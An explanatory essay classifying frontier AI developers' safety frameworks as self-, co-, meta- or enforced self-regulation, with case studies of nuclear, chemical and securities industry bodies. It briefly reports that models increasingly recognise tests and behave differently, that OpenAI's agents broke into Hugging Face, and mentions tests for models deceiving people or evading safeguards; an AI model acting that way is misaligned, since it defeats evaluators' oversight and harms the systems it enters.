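# Self-regulation, meta-regulation and enforced self-regulation of frontier AI developers

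## Firm-written safety rules and the theories applied to them

Self-regulation, meta-regulation and enforced self-regulation are ways of governing a firm through rules the firm writes for itself. In self-regulation, a firm or an industry makes and applies rules for its own conduct. In meta-regulation, an outside regulator sets out to make firms set up and run internal regulation. In enforced self-regulation, each firm writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them is an offence. Scholars have studied such arrangements for over forty years in nuclear power, chemicals, mining, finance and food, and have theories about when firm-written rules work and how they fail.

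Those theories now apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a document in which the developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

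### What a safety framework contains

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or can help a person do, that could kill many people or cause enormous damage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve safety frameworks. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped Anthropic develop the first such framework. The capabilities that appear most often are helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks and automating AI research. For each one, the developer typically sets a threshold, the level at which it thinks its ordinary precautions are no longer enough. It then runs tests, called evaluations, to see whether a model has reached that level. Some evaluations use questions designed with biologists. Others, called uplift trials, measure how much a model helps novices with a task.

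A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model elsewhere. To limit misuse, the developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors for abuse. Most frameworks also contain conditions under which the developer will hold back a release or stop development. METR's counts for each element, as of December 2025, were as follows.

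| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

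All twelve developers promise safeguards and provide for revising their safety policies. Some leave out one or more of the elements that would constrain them: a threshold, a duty to stop, and a commitment to test thoroughly enough to find the capabilities a model has.

Firms decide internally whether to release a model, but the decision-maker varies. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates decide, and at Naver, the board or its risk management committee does. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board of four of its own officers.

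Even for the same risk, developers set different thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level for biology asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level covers both a person with a general scientific education seeking a known weapon and a PhD-level expert seeking a new one. Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm to expect if people with low to medium resources have the model. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how the consequences also vary. Meta commits to stopping development at its highest risk level. NVIDIA's highest level requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's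 own AI ethics committee. Few developers put a number on the risk they will accept, although doing so is normal practice in aviation and nuclear power.

Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. Twenty have promised one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, drawn up for a 2024 summit in Seoul, but eight of those had not published one by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no published framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), along with IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose document covers AI that runs on its devices. These counts go out of date quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now has version 3.4.

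### A running example

Suppose a developer's framework contains this rule: *if testing shows the model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until safeguards A and B pass a test.* The rule is invented, but it has the usual form. Bengio and colleagues call such rules if-then commitments. In their example, a model's ability to meaningfully assist novices with weapons of mass destruction triggers tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

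The type of regulation depends on who wrote the rule, who approved it, who checks that the developer follows it, and what happens if the developer does not. In pure self-regulation, the developer writes and approves the rule, checks its own compliance, and decides what, if anything, to do about a breach.

The developer that wrote the rule also chose its wording, and the wording matters. "Novice", "real help", "pass" and "shows" all need definitions before anyone can say whether the developer kept its promise. In 2025 several developers, including Anthropic, found that their tests could neither establish that a new model had crossed a threshold nor rule it out. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic applied its stronger protections as a precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the invented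 rule, a less cautious firm could have released the model without them and still complied, because an inconclusive test does not show that a model has crossed the threshold.

### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A government that writes the rule itself has two standard options. A prescriptive rule specifies the measures a firm must take, such as installing safeguards A and B. China has moved partly in this direction. Zhang and colleagues describe a national standard from April 2025, recommended but not compulsory, whose technical specifications run from the collection of training data to monitoring after release and cover 31 categories of risk. A performance-based rule specifies the result and leaves the means to the firm. For example, a law might require that novices using the model succeed at a set laboratory exercise no more often than novices using only a search engine.

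The distinction concerns what a rule demands, whoever wrote it. The running example mixes both kinds, because it names two safeguards and also requires them to pass a test.

A regulator needs to know which measures work in order to prescribe them, and if it prescribes a result instead, it needs one that it can measure. Both requirements are hard to meet in frontier AI, which gives the regulator a reason to ask the firm. Bengio and colleagues report thin evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, and they note that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

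### The case for firm-written rules, and the case against

The developer trained the model, ran the tests and built the safeguards, so it knows things that no official knows. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers have only limited information about how developers test and monitor their models. President Trump made the same point when six developers signed a White House accord in September 2026, telling reporters that the models are very complex and very hard for an outsider to get into (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The argument is a good one, but part of the gap depends on access, which developers can grant or refuse. Five of them have agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release.

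Firms can update their own safety rules faster than legislatures can pass laws, which matters because AI changes within months. Legislation takes years to pass and more time to come into force. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the strongest federal bill now under discussion, would take effect only after 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, then revised it twice in April and once in May. But firms can also weaken their rules this quickly.

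Regulators also worry about how firms react to rules from outside. Staff who had no part in writing a rule may resent it and do the minimum. They may also game it. If a statute named the exact test in the running example, a developer could train its model to do badly on that test and leave the underlying knowledge in place. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, documents resistance to California's S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry opposed the bill heavily and the governor vetoed it, while milder bills that mirror what companies already do became law. CSIS reads the companies' preference for flexible rules as a wish to keep their independence, not necessarily a wish to do less about safety. The episode is evidence about lobbying, but it does not show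 whether the stricter rule would have worked.

One objection to all this is that whoever writes a rule has an interest in its content. The developer in the running example decides what counts as "real help", and it knows that a strict definition could delay a product while a rival releases one. It would bear all the losses from the delay but only a fraction of the harm from a pandemic. A catastrophe could ruin the developer, so it has its own reasons to avoid one, but those reasons are weaker than the public's.

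The frameworks give the objection some support. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve documents for the nonprofit SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Developers qualify the most consequential steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and often leave it unclear who has the final say. Several measure their risk against that of their competitors, so if they all became riskier together, none would be in breach. Ignorance of better practice explains only part of the low scores, because a company that adopted the best commitment its peers had already made on each criterion would score 54%.

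These scores compare what companies wrote down with an ideal that SaferAI's own researchers helped design, and a company with a vague document may still be careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. An honest company that does not yet know which safeguards will work would probably write vaguely too, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether vagueness reflects self-interest or uncertainty.

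A change of wording under competitive pressure is more telling. In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest scorer, removed its commitment to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited a collective action problem, roughly that one firm's pause achieves little if the others carry on. That may well be true, and Anthropic was open about it. But the removal also fits the objection's prediction, since the company dropped a burdensome rule it had written for itself once it had reason to.

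### From 2023 to December 2026

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to write their own, and four more joined them later. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. California then enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. These two laws made the framework a legal duty for large developers. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later.

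In April 2026, two months after it gave up its pause commitment, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House responded in June with an executive order that lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release. By then Illinois had approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires outside evaluation.

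Events moved faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with other leading developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month, the plan was for a body without government oversight that would start by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites The Information. The White House accord followed on 29 September, and Trump said its signatories are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

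*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes California's November proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors of AI labs as sweeping. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that several developers signed ten principles for responsible development in early December, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. According to Hashim and colleagues, by 4 December three serious federal bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft, and a White House task force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

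## Who writes, approves and enforces: a classification

The word "self-regulation" can cover both a policy a company posts on its website and a framework California requires it to have. The company can withdraw the policy whenever it likes, but it could face a penalty for breaching the framework. Regulatory scholars use several terms to distinguish such arrangements. The invented rule about biological weapons, which requires a developer to hold back a model until safeguards A and B pass a test, would work differently under each arrangement.

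### Four arrangements

In self-regulation by a single firm, the developer writes the rule, judges whether it has kept it, and can delete it.

Co-regulation adds a law that sets the goals, and industry and others help the state write the detailed rules that meet them. A statute might require developers to stop their models from helping novices make biological weapons. Developers, officials and outside experts would then negotiate a code that defines "real help" and names safeguards A and B for every developer. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of an Australian code for supermarket checkout scanners, which retailers, a government commission and consumer groups negotiated. Under the code, a customer charged the wrong price for a product gets it free.

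*Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) defines meta-regulation as deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations. A regulator would press each developer to have a working system for finding and controlling the biological risk, but each developer could write a different rule. A framework that a developer writes only to reassure customers is not meta-regulation, because no regulator set out to induce it. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) places both self-regulation and meta-regulation between two extremes, in which government either leaves businesses to act in their own interests or takes away their discretion by threatening sanctions.

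Enforced self-regulation is a stricter form of meta-regulation, because the regulator must approve the rules the firm writes. The regulator could send the developer's rule back because "real help" was too vague. Once the regulator approved the rule, releasing the model before safeguards A and B had passed would be illegal. The state negotiates with one firm at a time under enforced self-regulation, whereas under co-regulation, as Ayres and Braithwaite use the term, it deals with an industry association.

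### Black's four types

In 1996 the legal scholar Julia Black sorted self-regulation by industry groups according to how far the government is involved. Black (2001), in *Decentring Regulation*, restates the four types:

- **Voluntary:** the government plays no part, direct or indirect, in promoting or requiring the rules.
- **Coerced:** the industry writes and imposes rules, but only in response to a threat of legislation.
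- **Sanctioned:** the industry writes the rules and the government approves them. ("Sanctioned" here means approved, not punished.)
- **Mandated:** the government requires or appoints a group to write and enforce rules within a broad framework that the government sets.

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be voluntary or coerced, since it would have no government oversight. Google has also proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which is closer to the mandated type. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that industry would fund this organization and government would supervise it. Developers would self-certify to it before releasing a significantly more capable model.

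### Where the authors use the same word differently

Self-regulation can be individual, when one firm sets rules for itself, or industry-wide, when a group sets rules for its members. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, argue that the industry-wide kind can be an effective and efficient means of social control in some contexts. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *Regulatory Theory* (2017), reserve the word "self-regulation" for that kind and call the individual kind "voluntarism". In their terms, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is not self-regulation. The distinction matters whatever the two kinds are called, because an industry body can put pressure on a member that falls behind, while a firm acting alone has no such body overseeing it.

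Other writers use "self-regulation" even more broadly. Black found a Canadian government guide stating that there was "nothing voluntary about self regulation", because in Canada the term meant powers the state had delegated to the professions. Britain's National Consumer Council included some government rules among its eight forms of self-regulation because officials had consulted the industry while drafting them.

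"Co-regulation" also has several meanings. For Ayres and Braithwaite it usually means that government oversees or ratifies an industry association's rules. An Australian government guide that Black cites uses the term only for arrangements with some backing in legislation, while other writers use it for self-regulation under threat of a statute. American nuclear operators' self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is often cited as a model, but Gunningham and Sinclair call it co-regulation because the institute ultimately relied on the government regulator's power to close a plant.

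Grabosky, also writing in *Regulatory Theory*, traces "meta-regulation" back to at least 1983, when one political scientist used it for cost–benefit analysis of the government's own regulation. Grabosky describes a much broader sense that includes pressure from banks, insurers and large customers. In this sense, an insurer that refused to cover a developer that lacked a safety framework would be a meta-regulator. According to the website *What is meta-regulation?*, the term is probably best known for an arrangement in which a business submits its own rules to a regulator for approval, which is close to enforced self-regulation. Coglianese notes that some writers treat meta-regulation and management-based regulation as the same thing. Reserving "management-based regulation" for laws that require firms to plan is more useful, since a regulator can also induce firms to regulate themselves without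 such a law. Of these definitions of meta-regulation, Coglianese's suits frontier AI best because it separates what a regulator does from what the market does.

### Five questions

Because there is so little agreement about names, it is safer to classify schemes by who does what. Ayres and Braithwaite compare a self-regulating firm to a government with three branches, because it makes rules, monitors itself and punishes breaches. The state can hand over one of these jobs and keep the others. A FindLaw entry on self-regulation uses two scales. One runs from rules that are private to a firm to rules that a minister or public authority approves. The other runs from binding law, through norms backed by penalties such as ostracism, to standards that firms follow only if they wish. Black's types add the question of whether anyone requires the firm to have rules. Together, these sources give five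 questions.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule? | Who must have one? | Who approves it? | Who monitors it? | Who punishes a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own framework | The company | Nobody | The company | The company | The company, if it chooses |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each signatory | The 20 signatories, by promise | Each signatory | Each signatory; outsiders can read what it publishes | Nobody |
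| Planned industry standards body | The body and its members | Its members | The body | The body, if members give it the power | The body, if members give it the power |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The White House and the developers | The six signatories, by promise | The White House and the developers | The signatories, "policing each other" | Nobody, in law |
| SB 53 | Each developer | Large frontier developers, by law | Each developer | The developer, which must report serious incidents to the state | California's attorney general |
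| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts drafted the Code; each signatory writes a framework under it | Signatories, though the AI Act also binds developers that do not sign | The European Commission approved the Code, not each framework | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission, under the AI Act |
| A licensing bill | The legislature or an agency, perhaps using the developer's own proposals | Any developer that wants to release a covered model | The licensing agency | The licensing agency | The licensing agency, by refusing or revoking a licence |

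Developers write their own frameworks under SB 53 and the EU Code, but as the approval column shows, no official has to approve them. Only a licensing bill would change that. In 2023, Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license models for deployment and data centres for training. Such licensing would be ordinary government regulation if the regulator wrote all the conditions itself, and enforced self-regulation if the licence depended on the regulator approving the developer's own framework.

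Monitoring has also been contentious. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement, according to CSIS. The final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

### A pledge made under threat

In Black's scheme, a pledge that developers sign while legislators are considering a stricter law is coerced if the industry acted only because of the threat. Classifying the pledge therefore means guessing what the firms would have done without the threat. The supermarket scanner code looks coerced on this test, because it gave retailers a way to avoid a bill, already before one Australian parliament, that would have required a price on every item.

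The White House accord is harder to classify. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in spring 2026 that the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove that models with significant security implications were safe before releasing them. But the June order was voluntary, so the threat of federal requirements had weakened three months before the accord. State requirements remained a threat, since Illinois had by then approved a bill requiring outside evaluation.

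Companies also differ in which regulations they fear. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block dangerous releases, while Meta rejects government review before release. The prospect of licensing puts pressure on a company with Meta's position, but it can hardly coerce one that has asked for something similar. The same pledge could therefore be coerced for one company and voluntary for another.

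Black's four types do not cover pledges that governments encourage without making threats, such as the Seoul commitments. Governments promoted these commitments at a summit, so they were not voluntary by Black's strict definition.

It is probably best to treat coercion as a matter of degree, and to ask whether the threat of state regulation remains after firms sign. A UK government review of self-regulation and co-regulation discusses this threat, implicit or explicit, as one of the elements such initiatives rely on. If firms signed because of the threat, they will have less reason to comply once it fades.

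### SB 53 and the missing approval

Ayres and Braithwaite call their model "enforced" because the state both requires the firm to regulate itself and can enforce the rules that the firm wrote. SB 53 meets both conditions. A large developer must have a framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it.

But their model also requires approval. An agency would send back rules that were not strict enough, and it could not accept any that fell below minimum standards set in legislation. California's SB 53 has no approval step, so it is meta-regulation with a penalty rather than enforced self-regulation in the full sense.

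If the state punishes departures from a text that it never approved, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A developer that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" runs much less risk of a clear breach than one that promises not to release a model until safeguards A and B pass a test. Publication gives some protection against this, because journalists, customers and legislators can recognize a weak framework. But Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, without needing an official's consent.

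More monitoring would not necessarily help. Google has proposed annual audits that would at first focus on whether a company followed its own stated process. A company with a weak framework could do as well in such an audit as one with a strong framework.

### The same text before and after a law

On 1 January 2026 California first required some developers to have a safety framework. Those developers' existing frameworks changed type that day, even if the text stayed the same, because the types describe who has power over a document, not what it contains. Each developer still wrote and approved its own framework, but it could no longer choose to have none, and the attorney general could now act on a breach.

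Some scholars would disagree. Black describes a use of "self-regulation" that means the rules and controls inside a single organisation, and it matters little whether the law requires them. A framework would then be self-regulation both before and after the law required it. That usage suits a study of how a company's safety team works, but it doesn't distinguish voluntary commitments from legal obligations.

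Once a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, its managers have more reason to make sure that staff follow it, and its lawyers have more reason to soften the wording. A law like SB 53 could therefore improve compliance but also lead developers to weaken their promises, perhaps soon.

### What the label predicts

The type of regulation helps predict who can change a rule and how quickly. A developer can drop a voluntary promise overnight. A signatory of the EU Code cannot rewrite the Code by itself, and a firm under enforced self-regulation would need its regulator to agree to any change. The type is also some indication of how lenient a rule will be. The UK government review warns that standards may fall when firms have too much say in designing a programme, which is a reason to be wary wherever a firm alone approves its rules.

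The classification does not show how strict a rule is or whether anyone follows it. A cautious company may write a tougher rule for itself than a legislature would. Black thinks the usual lists of self-regulation's advantages and disadvantages are of limited use, because the results depend on its form and setting. She also points out that the "self" in self-regulation is misleading. A dealer in an investment bank gets rules from compliance officers, risk managers and auditors, and the bank has to make the dealer obey them. An AI company likewise needs the knowledge, capacity and motivation to control its engineers, as a government regulator would.

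Labels affect politics too. Black notes that when a government relies on self-regulation, the public often concludes that it is not serious about the problem. Australian and British government guides advised against using self-regulation for particularly high-risk activities. A developer or a minister therefore has a reason to prefer a name like "co-regulation", whatever the arrangement involves.

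Scholars can also use labels to protect a theory. Fiona Simon's book *Meta-Regulation in Practice* criticises meta-regulation on the basis of electricity reform in Australia. Coglianese replies that the regulators in that case were passive, defensive and weak, so the book describes regulatory abdication and not meta-regulation. He may be right about the Australian case, but if scholars reclassify every failure that involves a weak regulator, no such failure can count against the theory. They can avoid this problem by classifying an arrangement by its formal powers before anyone knows how it turned out. SB 53, for example, gives California's attorney general the power to punish a breach, and its classification should stay the same even if the attorney general never brings a case.

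## When industry self-regulation works

Whether an industry body will pressure a member that falls behind depends a good deal on the industry. When the public judges firms together, each firm benefits from the others' good behavior but can save money by behaving slightly worse itself. Much of the research on self-regulation is about what stops firms from doing this.

Self-regulation works better when an industry has few firms, because they will notice if one of them cheats, and when the firms share a reputation, because they will then care about the cheating. Their conduct has to be visible, at least to one another. Some body must be able to punish members, and a government should be ready to step in if that body fails. The firms' private interest should also be close to the public interest. Neil Gunningham, who has studied several industries with Rees and with Sinclair, thinks it naive to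 rely on an industry's goodwill when the two are far apart. These conditions come largely from case studies, so nobody knows how many of them an industry can do without.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The standard example of successful self-regulation is American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the utilities that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The title of Joseph Rees's account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the operators saw their position. They thought the industry might not survive a second accident, whoever caused it, so even the best-run utility depended on the worst-run to operate safely.

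INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes engineers on loan from other utilities, spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work. It compares what it sees with INPO's own standards, which go beyond the legal minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and reports its findings to the utility's chief executive. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5.

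INPO does not publish the grades. In the years Rees studied, its president showed them once a year, company by company, at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives. An executive at the bottom of the list had to face peers who understood what the grade meant and knew that a poor performer put their own companies at risk. Utilities also buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own together, which requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when setting premiums.

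Peer pressure was not always enough. For several years INPO criticised how Philadelphia Electric ran its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the company did little about it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company blaming its senior management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing. The NRC benefited too, because INPO's inspectors knew more about running a plant than most of the NRC's own inspectors did.

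The industry's record improved a great deal. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and no utility stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison. Both INPO and the NRC missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

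The public also sees very little of this system. INPO gave the NRC reports on safety incidents on condition that they stay confidential, and a public interest group sued to get them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret. The operators argue that people speak more openly to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. That is probably true, but the secrecy means outsiders have to trust INPO.

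### Chemical plants under Responsible Care

The American chemical industry began from a similar position. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and opinion turned against chemical companies in general. Later that decade their trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept a set of principles and implement six codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. But each company assessed its own progress, and the association did not send inspectors. It could in theory expel a member, but it did not use that power to enforce the codes.

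Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with that expected for a plant of its size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, as a programme should want, but members then improved more slowly than non-members.

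Plants report their own emissions, so members may simply have reported more honestly. But a later study using different methods, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), reached a similar result. It compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, while pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year.

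The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a fall of 69%. The programme had no outside inspectors or effective sanctions for accidents either. The most likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, a weak programme can still work where a company's interests are close to the public's, and the usual summary of Responsible Care as a failure is too simple.

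The programme also protected its members' reputations. Michael Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical firm hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry set up Responsible Care. Investors seem to have rewarded the industry for the programme even though it was doing little about emissions.

In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require independent certification. Outside auditors now visit a member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the association publishes figures on each company's performance. This removed the most obvious weakness, that each company assessed itself. But the auditors certify a company's system for managing its emissions and set no limit on the emissions themselves. Researchers have studied the period since certification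 began much less than the years before it, so it is hard to say whether the change made members pollute less.

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined individual promises to self-regulate rather than an industry programme. It studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The federal Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for and reported their own violations. Short and Toffel treated accepting this offer as a promise to self-regulate, and asked which facilities went on to comply better.

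Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to self-regulate when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to change, were also less likely to follow through.

This complicates the condition about a credible threat from the state. A company that promises under direct threat may see the promise as something it gives in exchange for being left alone. Regular inspection seems to work differently, perhaps because it assures a company willing to spend money on compliance that its competitors must do so too. The study compares firms that chose to make a promise, so part of the difference may come from the kind of firm rather than the inspections. Still, the study concludes that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement,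 and Peach Bottom supports that conclusion.

### From the Hassabis proposal to the Standards Authority

The frontier AI industry's plan for its own standards body began as a proposal for one under federal oversight. On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, published the proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, which means an industry-run body that sets rules for its members, in this case American stockbrokers, and can discipline them. Industry would mostly fund the AI version, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who develop models that anyone can download.

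Under this plan, a model that scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as "frontier-class", wherever it came from. At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by a model to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests roughly every three months and eventually add tests that developers had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

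The Trump administration had a similar idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). The SEC is an odd supervisor for AI, but there was a legal reason to choose it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) points out that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

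That plan stalled, which Stan attributes to a lack of support within the administration for a draft executive order. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also opposed it publicly, according to a Chinese account of reporting by The Information (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

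The result is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Most public information about it comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* and summaries of that report from late September. The authority would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit outside auditors. It would also turn developers' existing promises into specific practices. In the running example, it could define what counts as "real help" in making a biological weapon, and every member would use that definition.

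According to 李, the working group had not decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to do enough. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Center, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

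### FINRA without the SEC

FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, but most of its power comes from the state. The law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to be members, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from the people FINRA punishes.

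FINRA therefore does not need all the conditions that helped INPO. It has more than 3,000 member firms, far too many for their chief executives to shame one another in a single room, but the law makes up for the missing peer pressure. An AI body that copied FINRA's funding and functions without a supervisor would lack the supervision that makes the model work, and would need another source of power over its members.

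| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Every US reactor operator | Members of the trade association | Most firms selling securities to the public, by law | Undecided; three founders |
| Who checks members? | INPO's teams | Each member checks itself | FINRA's examiners | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the authority |
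| What can a bad member lose? | Standing among peers, cheaper insurance | Membership, in theory | The right to do business | Undecided |
| Which government agency stands behind it? | The NRC, which can close a plant | None within the programme | The SEC | None |

FINRA has many critics, even though the SEC oversees it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none. A consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved the label. FINRA's count of zero is hard to defend, even though such a firm has an interest in finding bad brokers.

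Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, discuss FINRA's main protection against capture by its members, a requirement that governors who represent the public outnumber those from industry. Critics worry that the public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. The three also compare an AI body paid for by developers with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for deciding what "safe" means. No reports about the Standards Authority describe such a separation.

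### How frontier developers measure up

Frontier AI has few leading firms, which helps the authority. Three companies are enough to found it, and six signed the White House accord. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) included every operator, and nobody could enter the nuclear power industry without a reactor and a federal licence. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which, according to Claims Journal, rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A standards body for frontier AI has to deal with developers that are not members and may be based abroad.

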